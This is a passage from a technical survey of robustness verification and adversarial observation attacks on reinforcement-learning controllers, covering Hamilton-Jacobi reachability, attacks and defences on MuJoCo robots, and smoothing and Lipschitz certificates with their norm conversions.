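The cart-pole has only four state variables, but its controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 decisions in a ten-second run. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this frequency makes the enclosures too loose. CORA succeeded only after reducing each side of the starting box to 40% of its length, which leaves less than 3% of the volume. Wang and colleagues' certificate for a cart-pole holds forever, but it does not make the competition's result obsolete, because it shows only that a pole that starts exactly at rest and obeys linear equations stays within a limit. The competition's cart-pole has no disturbance,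 but it has nonlinear equations, starts anywhere in a box and must settle to within 0.001.

### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes a number for each point of a fixed grid over the state space, instead of using moving enclosures. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies it to controllers that act on an estimate of the state, which may be wrong by a bounded amount in each coordinate. The error may change at every moment, so it is a persistent observation perturbation.

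Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, with negative values for states that have already failed. The method computes V(x, t), the smallest distance to failure that the worst errors can bring about between time t and the end of the run. At the end, V equals l. The computation then goes backwards in small steps:

V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(next state, t + Δt) that any allowed error can cause

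Every state where V is positive at the start is safe for the whole run. In continuous time, this rule becomes a partial differential equation of Hamilton-Jacobi type.

For a simple controller, a formula gives the worst error at each point. For a neural network, Lin and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to bound the network's possible actions at each state under the possible errors, then let the attacker choose any action within those bounds. This method may classify safe states as unsafe, but it preserves the link between each state and its possible actions.

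Lin and colleagues' first case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from camera images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images and chose a separate limit for each quantity, rather than a single ε, so that the box formed by the limits covered a given share of the errors. The aircraft was safe up to a coverage of 99.68%.

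If each image independently had a 99.68% chance of an error within the box, all the errors in a run of 200 images would stay inside it only about 53% of the time, so 99.68% isn't the probability that a run is safe. The certificate doesn't cover a run with an error outside the box, though such a run may still be safe because the proof assumes the worst possible errors throughout. At 99.7% the original controller was unsafe, and the researchers used the same computation to find other settings that kept the aircraft on the runway.

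The second case is a lunar rover that moves like the unicycle at a constant speed of 1 metre per second. With its headlights off, the error in its position estimate grows by up to 0.1 metres per second in each coordinate, and the error in its heading estimate by up to 0.02 radians per second. The box of possible errors grows until the rover turns on its lights, which resets the error to zero but uses energy. The method computes how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state. For the original controller, which the neural network imitates, Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from every grid point, but these runs missed many unsafe states.

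In a separate test with a single obstacle and fixed errors of 0.5 metres and 0.1 radians, the researchers compared their method with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets. The table gives the volume, in square metres times radians, of the states that each method couldn't prove safe.

| Time span | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
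| 2 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the wrapping effect, since NNV enclosed the states in a box after every step. But when they ran NNV without these boxes, the ratio at one second fell only from 2.4 to 2.0, so most of the gap there must have other causes, such as looser bounds on the network or the physics. Without the boxes, the number of sets grew too fast for NNV to go much beyond one second.

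A fixed grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per dimension, three variables need a million points and the competition's unicycle would need 100 million. The quadrotor, with 12 variables, would need 10²⁴, whereas CORA verified it in 33 seconds. A grid also gives V only at its points, so the numerical solution has a small error that a strict proof would have to bound.

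## Simulated walking robots and a single perturbation size for all sensors

Researchers who train simulated walking robots mostly attack the controllers instead of verifying them, because the robots have too many variables to cover with a grid. A grid with 100 points per dimension would need 10²² points for a hopping robot with 11 variables, and a simulated humanoid has 376 variables. The researchers run the robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a standard set of tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged robot hops forward in a vertical plane. The controller reads the robot's height, its torso angle, three joint angles and six velocities, and sets three motor torques. The reward is roughly the forward speed plus a bonus for staying upright, and the run ends if the robot falls. The robots in Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two legs, and the one in Ant has four.

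### Seeing one state and moving from another

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard description of this kind of test, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the controller picks an action in each state, and the state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary ν, which gives the controller a false reading ν(s) of the state s, chosen from a permitted set. The controller acts on ν(s), but the robot moves from its true state s. In the experiments, the permitted set is an infinity-norm box around s.

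A small example by Zhang and colleagues has three states and two actions, A and B. Action B earns a point in state 1, and action A earns a point in states 2 and 3. Future points count for 1% less with each step, so without an attack, a controller that always chooses correctly scores 100. The adversary can show the controller any state as any other. Under attack, this controller scores 0, because the adversary shows it state 2 when it is in state 1, and state 1 when it is in state 2 or 3. A controller that flips a coin scores 50 whatever the adversary does. One that always picks A scores 100 if it starts in state 2 or 3, but 0 if it starts in state 1, because A keeps it there. Under attack, no controller that reacts only to the current reading is best from every starting state, so a single most robust controller may not exist.

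The adversary's problem is simpler because, once the controller is fixed, finding the worst false readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the robot's losses as the reward. The strongest attacks described below use this approach.

### Training with SA-PPO

Zhang and colleagues prove that an attack can lower the return by at most a constant times the largest change it can cause in the controller's action probabilities. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects an error in the constant, raising it from 19,802 to 20,000 for a 1% discount per step and rewards between −1 and 1. The return can't fall by more than 200 in that case anyway, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than 0.01, and it is more useful as a reason to keep the actions steady than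 as a guarantee.

SA-PPO puts this into practice. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm that, like TRPO, limits how far one update may change the controller. During training, the torque of each motor j is a random draw around a mean μⱼ(s) with spread σⱼ. SA-PPO adds a penalty for each state s that the robot visits:

the largest value, over all ŝ in the box, of ½ · (sum over j of (μⱼ(ŝ) − μⱼ(s))² / σⱼ²)

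The gradient of this expression is zero at ŝ = s, so Zhang and colleagues either search with noisy gradient steps or use bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the penalty. They increase ε slowly during training.

The more obvious approach, training the controller on attacked runs, failed badly. With attacks on half of the training steps, PPO scored 174 on Hopper even in tests without attacks, against 3,168 for ordinary PPO. SA-PPO scored about 3,500 to 3,700, depending on how it computed the penalty. The penalty's weight matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues chose it from six values, while Andam and colleagues adjust it during training, raising it whenever the controller isn't robust enough.

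Bound propagation also gives certificates, but only for the action at a single step. Zhang and colleagues applied the same penalty to DDPG, an algorithm whose controller outputs one definite action. On Hopper, where torques range from −1 to 1, the certified change in the action had an average 2-norm of at most 0.05, compared with 2.6 for ordinary DDPG. The best attack still reduced the reward from 3,128 to 1,202. Small errors in the torque can add up over a run, and Zhang and colleagues note that a certificate for the reward would also have to account for the robot's dynamics.

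### Critic, MAD and PA-AD

The following attacks all search the same box at every step, but they look for different things.

The Critic attack uses the critic, a second network that PPO trains to estimate how much reward will follow from a given state. PGD searches for the reading with the lowest estimate, but the robot isn't in the state that reading describes. A reading that suggests an imminent fall may trigger a recovery step, which needn't harm a robot that is standing safely. On Walker2d, an ordinary PPO controller scored 4,589 under Critic and 4,480 under random noise, so the noise did slightly more damage.

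The maximal action difference (MAD) attack searches for the sensor reading that changes the action most. SA-PPO's training penalizes the same quantity that MAD maximizes, so a good score against MAD is weak evidence that SA-PPO would resist other attacks.

PA-AD, from Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, plans ahead. It has two parts:

1. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning on whole runs, chooses the action that it wants the controller to take.
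2. An "actor" searches the box for the reading that brings the controller's action closest to that target.

The director can accept a harmless step now to cause a fall later. It also has less to learn than SA-RL, an older attack that learns the sensor errors directly. For Ant, the director chooses 8 torques instead of 111 errors. Sun and colleagues prove that a perfect director would produce the most damaging attack possible, but training only approximates a perfect director.

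The table gives their results for ordinary PPO controllers, with ε = 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for the other two.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| SA-RL | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

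SA-RL was a stronger attack than PA-AD on HalfCheetah, so a tester can't safely run just one of them. PA-AD also found weaknesses in controllers that had seemed robust. For example, on Ant, SA-PPO scored 4,292 without an attack, 4,662 under MAD, 2,511 under SA-RL and −1,296 under PA-AD.

A more extreme example is a simple pendulum on a cart, which has four sensor values. An ordinary DDPG controller kept its perfect score of 1,000 under four of the five attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, including Critic and MAD. The fifth attack, which learns its own estimate of how good each action is in the true state, cut the score to 92.

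Random noise isn't a standard test either. Zhang and colleagues report a score of 2,915 for a Hopper controller under random noise, while Sun and colleagues report 2,101 with the same ε. The controller seems to be the same one, since both papers give its score without an attack as 3,167 with a spread of 542. Learned attacks also vary in strength with their training settings, though Sun and colleagues found PA-AD less sensitive to these than SA-RL. Andam and colleagues test their controllers against a large and varied population of attackers.

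### What one ε means for heights, angles and velocities

A Hopper observation includes values in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Zhang and colleagues apply ε after normalisation, which divides each value by a typical spread. In their DDPG experiments, that spread is the standard deviation over runs of an ordinary controller, so the physical error allowed on each sensor is ε times that sensor's standard deviation.

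Suppose the standard deviations are 0.1 metres for the height, 0.1 radians for the torso angle and 4 radians per second for a joint velocity. With normalisation and ε = 0.075, the attacker can change the height by 7.5 millimetres, the angle by 0.43 degrees and the joint velocity by 0.3 radians per second. Without normalisation, the same ε would allow changes of 7.5 centimetres, 4.3 degrees and 0.075 radians per second. The first two limits are ten times as large and the third is a quarter as large, so neither box contains the other.

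Normalisation stops the choice of units from deciding the result, but standard deviations, like the scales of the aircraft networks, don't reflect sensor accuracy. A robot that bounces higher has a larger spread in height, so the same ε lets an attacker change its height reading by more millimetres. If each controller comes with its own normalisation constants, two controllers tested at ε = 0.075 are tested against physical errors of different sizes. Using one baseline controller's constants for every controller avoids this.

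For the aircraft networks, ε was a fraction of an input's whole range, whereas for the walking robots it is a fraction of the input's standard deviation. If readings are spread evenly over a range, their standard deviation is 29% of that range, so an ε of 0.05 would allow an error of 1.4% of the range for the robots, compared with 5% for the aircraft networks.

Researchers also choose a different ε for each task:

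| Task | Sensor values | ε |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 |
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 (Sun and colleagues) or 0.2 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| InvertedPendulum | 4 | 0.3 |
| Reacher | 11 | 1.5 |

Reacher's ε is thirty times Walker2d's. Reacher is an arm that moves its tip to a target and can't fall over, so comparable harm probably requires much larger errors. These values make each test informative, but they don't measure how well each task's controllers cope with real sensors. Attackers can also have much more scope in one task than in another with the same ε. Hopper and Humanoid share the value 0.075, but the corners of the Humanoid box are almost six times as far from the centre in the 2-norm because Humanoid has many more sensors.

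### One robot, eleven sensors and four attacks

Chen, Liu and Katz, who had criticized such empirical choices of ε, shifted one Hopper sensor at a time by a constant amount. They used an ordinary PPO controller that had a reward of 3,548 without a shift. The table shows its average reward over 20 runs for five of the eleven sensors.

| Shifted sensor | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 2,169 | 1,094 |
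| Torso angle | 3,576 | 3,584 |
| Vertical velocity | 3,035 | 995 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3,396 | 415 |
| Foot joint velocity | 2,966 | 1,744 |

A single ε cannot reflect both how sensitivity differs between sensors and how their ranking changes with the size of the shift. A shift of 0.2 in height reduced the robot's reward by 39%, while the same shift in torso angle did not reduce it. Height is the most sensitive reading at 0.2, and torso angular velocity is the most sensitive at 0.4.

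This experiment tested only constant, positive shifts in one sensor at a time, so it doesn't show that errors in the torso angle are safe. As in the cart-pole example, an error can do much more harm if it changes sign in time with the system's motion.

For the comparison of attacks, Chen and colleagues trained controllers with four methods. Besides PPO and SA-PPO, they used ATLA-PPO, from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), which trains a controller and an attacker in turn, and WocaR-PPO, which favours actions with a good worst-case outcome. They measured the discounted return, in which each reward counts 1% less than the one before. These are the losses on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.20:

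| | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return without attack | 422 | 349 | 346 | 331 |
| Loss under random noise | 100 | 1 | 17 | 7 |
| Loss under Critic | 141 | 2 | 50 | 7 |
| Loss under MAD | 304 | 7 | 181 | 28 |
| Loss under PA-AD | 399 | 12 | 259 | 44 |

At the same ε, random noise reduced the PPO controller's return by 24%, and PA-AD reduced it by 95%. PA-AD at ε = 0.05 reduced the return more than random noise did at ε = 0.15. A statement such as "the controller tolerates ε = 0.20" therefore means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

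SA-PPO's loss of at most 12 points is impressive, but it lost more on other robots at the same ε. The worst attack lowered its score by 28 points on Hopper and by 129 on Walker2d, where it started at 298.

### A box fitted to the controller

Chen and colleagues choose a tolerated loss of return, β, and look for the largest box that keeps the loss within β, instead of choosing ε and measuring the loss. The box has a separate half-width for every sensor. These half-widths change from state to state, because a robot about to fall should get a narrower box than one standing firmly.

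An exact solution would require knowing which states the robot visits under the worst attack, so they approximate:

1. They estimate the loss on states that the robot visits without an attack, using an extra network that predicts how much better or worse each action is than the controller's usual one. They add a penalty, with weight α, for perturbations that change the action a lot.
2. At each state they approximate the predicted loss by a quadratic function of the sensor errors. Its gradient measures the harm from very small errors, and its curvature measures how quickly the harm grows.
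3. They replace the curvature with a more pessimistic version that treats each sensor separately.
4. They choose the half-widths with the largest total whose predicted loss, averaged over the visited states, uses up the budget. The budget per step is 1% of β.

In the solution, each sensor's half-width is an allowance κ minus the size of that sensor's gradient, all divided by the sensor's curvature. κ is the same for all of the controller's sensors and grows with β.

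A made-up controller has two sensors and a single state. The sensors' gradients are 0.1 and 0.4, and their curvatures are 0.8 and 0.9. For β = 20 the budget is 0.2, which gives κ = 0.5. The first sensor gets a half-width of (0.5 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.5, and the second gets (0.5 − 0.4)/0.9 = 0.11. The predicted losses are 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to the budget.

This box still depends on the units, because the method maximises the sum of the half-widths. If we express the second sensor in units half as large, its half-width counts double in that sum. Repeating the calculation and converting back gives half-widths of 0.28 and 0.27. The predicted loss is the same, but the second sensor no longer looks more delicate than the first. A fitted box therefore needs stated normalisation constants, as a uniform one does.

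### How well the tolerance holds

Chen and colleagues fitted boxes in 48 settings, combining three robots, four training methods and four values of the tolerance β. The largest loss under the four attacks stayed within β in 77% of the settings and within 1.25β in 85%. Seven of the eleven failures were on Walker2d. At the highest tolerance, β = 40, five of the twelve settings failed, and the box for SA-PPO on Walker2d allowed a loss of 128.

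The 77% is probably too favourable, because a stronger attack could push more settings over the limit. One result suggests that the attacks missed something. For PPO on HalfCheetah, the largest observed loss was 12.3 at β = 5 but only 3.9 at β = 10. The β = 10 box contains the β = 5 box, so its true worst-case loss can't be smaller, and the drop must be due to either chance or a weak attack. Some boxes also seem too small, such as the one for PPO on Hopper with β = 20, where the worst loss was 2.7.

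The loss depends heavily on α, which Chen and colleagues tune separately for each robot and training method. For WocaR-PPO on Hopper with β = 40, the loss was 21.7 with α = 0.2 and 189 with α = 0.15. They also prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed β. For α = 0.15, this limit is about 3.3 million times the square of the largest advantage (the amount by which one action can be better or worse than the controller's average), so it guarantees nothing in practice for a return of a few hundred points.

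A late fall also barely changes the discounted return. If a robot earns a steady reward and falls at step 450 of 1,000, it keeps 99% of its discounted return but only 45% of its total reward. Something like this happened to SA-PPO on Hopper. With β = 20, PA-AD lowered the discounted return by 3%, well within the tolerance, but lowered the total reward by 44%, from 3,203 to 1,803. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the average reward instead.

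### Choosing between a uniform and a fitted box

A uniform box is easy to reproduce because anyone who has ε and the normalisation constants can build the same box for any controller. A verifier can also search it. Two controllers tested in the same box are subject to the same errors, so their losses are comparable if the attacks are equally good. But nobody can tell from ε alone whether the errors are plausible or how much harm to expect.

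A fitted box can show an engineer which sensors need to be accurate, and when. But each controller gets a different box, so comparing controllers by their losses in those boxes is misleading. On HalfCheetah with β = 20, PPO lost at most 17 points and WocaR-PPO at most 20, whereas in the uniform box with ε = 0.20 they lost 399 and 44. With fitted boxes, the difference in robustness appears in the widths of the boxes, so a fair comparison has to include those widths, which depend on a learned estimate, a quadratic approximation and a tuned α.

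Varying the perturbation size with the state may be more useful in training, where controllers don't all have to face the same test. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot crossing a narrow bridge. Strong perturbations in open terrain teach the robot to recover, but on the bridge they make the task impossible, and it learns nothing. Their attacks therefore vary in size so that a set share of the return at stake remains achievable. Within each state, the same size applies to all sensors.

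A box with half-widths from data sheets or measured errors, as in Lin and colleagues' taxiing experiment, would describe the robot's actual sensors, which neither the uniform nor the fitted box does. Its half-widths would differ between sensors but wouldn't depend on the controller's sensitivity, and both PGD and bound propagation handle unequal half-widths as easily as equal ones. A simulated robot has no data sheet, which may be why these tasks have used a single ε for so long.

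## Robustness certificates in the Euclidean norm and what they imply for the infinity norm

The certificates for walking robots covered only one action at a time. Researchers can also get guarantees without searching a box of inputs, either by adding random noise to the readings, which hides small perturbations, or by building the network so that its output can't change quickly as its input changes. They usually state these guarantees in the 2-norm, sometimes with a single perturbation budget for a whole run, so anyone interested in infinity-norm perturbations has to convert them first.

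### Hiding an attack in noise

In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before passing it to the policy. The policy together with this noise is a smoothed policy.

Suppose σ is 0.2, the true reading is 0, and an attacker adds 0.2. The policy may then receive 0.3, but it could easily have received 0.3 without the attack. Because the two situations produce overlapping values, no policy can respond very differently to them. If a run succeeds with probability p under noise alone, then under any attack with a total 2-norm of at most B it succeeds with probability at least

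Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. The guaranteed probability is then 91% for B = σ, 63% for B = 2σ and 25% for B = 3σ.

"Success" can be any yes-or-no outcome, such as keeping a pole upright for 200 steps. The guarantee is therefore a closed-loop property that holds even if the attack changes some actions along the way. The guarantee requires no knowledge of the network or the physics. Kumar and colleagues estimate p by simulating 10,000 runs with noise and no attacker, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. In Cartpole, the policy earns one point for each step it survives, so the average score is the sum of the probabilities of surviving to each step. The researchers apply the formula to each of these 200 probabilities.

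The proof is harder than for an image classifier because each action reveals something about the noise the policy has just received, and the attacker can use this to choose the next perturbation. Kumar and colleagues prove that this adaptive attacker can do no more damage than one who uses the whole budget on one reading at the first step. They also construct a one-step game in which the attack does exactly as much damage as the formula allows, so nobody can improve the formula without assuming more about the policy or the task.

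### Why the plain policy has no guarantee

As Chen and colleagues point out, a smoothing certificate covers the smoothed policy, not the original one. For example, a controller might push the wrong way only for readings between 0.100 and 0.101. With σ = 0.2, a noisy reading lands in that interval at most 0.2% of the time, whatever the attacker does, so the smoothed controller may have an excellent certificate. Without noise, an attacker can make the controller push the wrong way at every step by moving a reading of 0 to 0.1005.

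An engineer who relies on the certificate therefore has to keep adding the noise during operation. Kumar and colleagues also add it during training, but too much noise still hides information that the policy needs.

In Cartpole and in a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed policy's guaranteed average score was higher than an ordinary policy's score under an actual attack. The smoothed policies scored much higher under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attack was weak. Their attack averages over 128 noise samples to find a harmful perturbation, but the policy acts on a single new sample that the attacker can't predict.

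### One budget for a whole run

B limits the 2-norm of all perturbations in the run taken together, like the energy limits in control theory. An attacker who changes each of n readings by ε at each of T steps uses a budget of ε√(nT). The certificate therefore covers an infinity-norm perturbation of size

ε = B/√(nT)

at every step. Cartpole has four readings and 200 steps, so B = 0.2 guarantees only 0.2/√800, or about 0.007. The same certificate would allow a single reading to be off by 0.2 at a single step. Dividing by √4 alone would give 0.1, which overstates the guarantee by a factor of 14.

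The formula also shows how fast the guarantee weakens as ε grows. The values in the table are for σ = 0.2 and an assumed 99% chance of success under noise alone.

| Error in every Cartpole reading at all 200 steps | Budget needed | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.06 | 98% |
| 0.007 | 0.20 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 0.57 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 1.41 | almost 0% |

The Cartpole policy bases each action on the last five observations, a total of 20 numbers. Kumar and colleagues let the attacker perturb each observation only once, when it arrives, so the attacker can change only four new numbers at each step. This is more realistic than the 2017 Atari attack, which could perturb the same screen differently each time it reached the network.

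Images make the conversion much worse. A Pong screen has 7,056 pixels and one round takes about 100 steps, so √(nT) is 840. To cover a change of 1/255 in every pixel, B must be 3.3. Even the guarantee for B = σ would need noise with a standard deviation of 3.3 on pixels that range from 0 to 1.

The certificates also gave no useful guarantee for a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has 21 goals. The formula has to allow for a game in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward. In Pong, each round depends only slightly on the one before, so an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds to do the same average damage. The amount of noise the policy can tolerate doesn't grow with that budget.

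*CROP* (2021) also smooths policies with noise and certifies them in the 2-norm, but its budget applies to each step separately. With four readings, a budget of 0.2 per step covers changes of up to 0.1 in every reading, however long the run.

### Certificates for average and risk-adjusted returns

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, compute a guaranteed average reward without first computing the probability of exceeding each possible score. They find the lowest average reward that an attack within the budget could produce by shifting the probabilities of different runs. Finding this minimum is a convex optimisation problem with two variables. They use 1,000 noisy runs to choose the variables' values and 10,000 more to compute a bound with 99% confidence.

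For 2-norm attacks on Cartpole and Freeway, Mu and colleagues' bound was higher than Kumar and colleagues' at larger budgets, though the advantage shrank as the noise increased. The budget again covers the whole run. Mu and colleagues also certify policies against 1-norm perturbations of the observations and against attackers who change a limited number of actions.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this method to users who want to avoid bad outcomes and not just a low average. They replace the average return with

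(1/β) · log(average of exp(β · return))

where β is negative. If a policy returns 0 or 2 with equal probability, its average is 1, but with β = −0.5 this measure is only 0.76. A policy that always returns 1 keeps its value of 1.

Their theory covers every p-norm with p ≥ 1 except the infinity norm, and their experiments use the 1-norm and the 2-norm. The perturbation budget covers the whole run. They found that training with moderate risk aversion usually raised the guarantee, even for a user who only cared about the average. For Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as the risk parameter β went from −0.3 to −0.7 in training, then fell at −0.8. In a machine maintenance task, they attribute the gain to a more cautious policy that repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the measured wear is less likely to change the decision.

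The gains were largest at large budgets, where the certificates are least informative about a typical run. In Lunar Lander, σ is 0.05 and the budget goes up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, or four standard deviations, Kumar and colleagues' formula already reduces a 99% chance of success to a guaranteed chance of less than 5%. At larger budgets, the bound depends mostly on the worst possible returns, and risk-averse training may help mainly by improving those.

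Li, Panda and Xiang simplify the calculation by assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues' theorem justifies this assumption for Gaussian noise and a total 2-norm budget, because spreading the budget over more steps can't make the two sets of runs easier to tell apart.

Their 1-norm certificate also holds for the 2-norm with the same budget, because the proof first bounds the effect of a perturbation by its 2-norm and then uses the fact that the 1-norm is at least as large. A budget of 0.2 therefore covers every perturbation with a 2-norm of at most 0.2. With four readings and 200 steps, this guarantees robustness to changes of up to 0.007 in each reading, while the general rule for the 1-norm would give only 0.2/800, or 0.00025.

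### Limiting how fast the output can change

A network is γ-Lipschitz in the 2-norm if changing its input by some distance never changes its output by more than γ times that distance. The policies of Barbara and colleagues have this property by construction, without any added noise. The pendulum controller that withstood their attack has γ = 4, so an input error of 0.11 can change its output by at most 0.44. The motor's torque ranges from −1 to 1.

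The bound applies to every input separately, so the perturbation budget is per step. It guarantees only that the torque changes little, not that the pendulum stays upright. The pendulum did stay upright when tested with a gradient attack on four successive windows of 50 steps. A smaller γ isn't always better. With γ = 3, the controller performed worse because swinging a pendulum up requires fairly abrupt changes of torque.

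Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so designers limit an upper bound on it instead. The simplest bound is the product of the layers' largest gains. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, and the next leaves x₁ unchanged and doubles x₂. Each layer's largest gain is 2, so the bound is 4, although the two layers together only double every input. A designer who limits the bound here gives up half of the sensitivity the limit was meant to allow.

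Barbara and colleagues compared four ways of building such layers on Pong. Spectral normalisation, which divides each layer's weights by the layer's largest gain, never produced a winning policy with γ at 20 or below. AOL, another conservative design, did no better. The Sandwich layer uses a tighter bound that accounts for the functions between the layers. Policies built from it became more robust without losing performance on clean images, as long as γ wasn't too small.

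The attacks on Pong used random noise, PGD in the 2-norm and PGD in the infinity norm. Lowering γ improved robustness to all three until γ = 5, where performance dropped. The successful 2-norm attacks seemed to shift the opponent's paddle and obscure the puck, while the infinity-norm attacks had no clear structure.

### A network built for the infinity norm

Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, avoid the conversion by building a policy, SortRL, that is 1-Lipschitz in the infinity norm. Each unit in the network does the following:

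1. It adds a learned constant to each of its inputs and takes the absolute values.
2. It sorts the results from largest to smallest.
3. It multiplies them by fixed positive weights, for example 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and adds them up.

If every input changes by at most ε, each absolute value and each entry of the sorted list also changes by at most ε. The weights sum to no more than 1, so the unit's output changes by at most ε. The same is true of every later layer, so the scores for the actions also change by at most ε.

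The policy takes the action with the highest score. An attack of size ε can lower that score by at most ε and raise the runner-up's by at most ε, so the decision can't change if the gap between the two scores is more than 2ε. With scores of 0.50 and 0.42, the critical size is at least 0.04, whether the input has four numbers or 7,056.

This is a strict limit. The four-input linear controller's weights would have to be divided by 5 to meet it, but by only 3.24 to meet a limit of 1 in the 2-norm. The scores may therefore end up closer together, which reduces the guarantee again. Nie and colleagues add a training term that widens the gap between the scores. They also train the network to copy an ordinary policy, because the outputs of the sorted layers drift upwards unless the network subtracts their average, and that average keeps changing during reinforcement learning.

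They report better robustness to infinity-norm attacks than earlier methods on classic control tasks and video games, especially for large ε. The design works only with discrete actions, so it can't replace the pendulum controller, which outputs a continuous torque. Barbara and colleagues didn't include it in their Pong comparison.

SortRL's budget applies to each step separately. In a deterministic system, if the gap exceeds 2ε at every state of a run, no attack of size ε can change any action, so the whole run stays the same. This argument fails if the gap is smaller at even one state. Such states are hard to avoid because the gap must be zero wherever the policy switches between actions.

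### Converting a certificate

The certificates differ in both the norm and the period that the budget covers:

| Method | Norm on observations | Budget covers | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 2 | Whole run | Chance of success, average reward |
| Mu and colleagues | 2 or 1 | Whole run | Average reward |
| Li, Panda and Xiang | 2 or 1 | Whole run | Risk-adjusted reward |
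| *CROP* | 2 | Each step | Same action, or total reward |
| Barbara and colleagues | 2 | Each step | Limited change in the output |
| Nie and colleagues | Infinity | Each step | Same action |

An infinity-norm perturbation of size ε can have a 2-norm of up to ε√n, so a Lipschitz bound of γ in the 2-norm becomes γ√n in the infinity norm, whereas a certified radius is divided by √n. The four-input linear controller has a 2-norm gain of √10.5, or 3.24, which multiplied by √4 gives a bound of 6.48. This bound is valid but 30% higher than the exact infinity-norm gain of 5, the sum of the controller's absolute weights. For an image of 84 by 84 pixels, √n is 84, so γ = 10 becomes 840. Under this bound, a change of 1/255 in every pixel could change the output by up to 3.3.

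A controller's true critical size can be much larger than the converted guarantee, because conversion gives only a minimum. Barbara and colleagues' Pong policies resisted infinity-norm attacks better than ordinary policies did, even though the converted bound is very loose. For example, a controller with 10,000 inputs might respond only to the first, with u = 0.4 + x₁. When all readings are 0, its critical size is 0.4 in every norm, because only x₁ matters, but converting from the 2-norm gives an infinity-norm bound of 0.004.

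When r is the exact critical size in the 2-norm, the infinity-norm critical size lies between r/√n and r. When r is only a certified radius, it gives no upper limit, since the controller may be more robust in both norms than the certificate shows. A successful gradient attack in the infinity norm would give an upper limit.

### Why smoothing struggles with many inputs

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for image classifiers, using a different kind of noise mostly can't remove the factor of √n. To guarantee an infinity-norm radius ε for every possible classifier, a smoothing method must add noise whose variance, in at least 99% of the inputs, grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

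Blum and colleagues conclude that, for the infinity norm, smoothing can do little better than certifying a radius in the 2-norm and dividing it by √n. Suppose an attacker adds ε to each of n pixels. The average of all pixels also shifts by ε, while independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel has a standard deviation of only σ/√n in the average. The noise therefore hides the shift only if σ is about ε√n or larger.

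*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives explicit formulas for independent noise. The table uses them with σ = 0.1 and probabilities under noise of 99% for the preferred action and 1% for the runner-up.

| Inputs | Radius guaranteed by Gaussian noise | Upper limit for uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.087 |
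| 12 | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| 7,056 (one Atari screen) | 0.0028 | 0.00005 |
| 12,000 (12 sensors over 1,000 steps) | 0.0021 | 0.00003 |

No other independent, symmetric noise with the same variance could certify more than about three times the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise does especially badly, even though it fills a box, as infinity-norm perturbations do. If an attack shifts that box slightly in every coordinate, the overlap between the old and new boxes shrinks by the same factor for each input, so it quickly approaches zero as the number of inputs grows.

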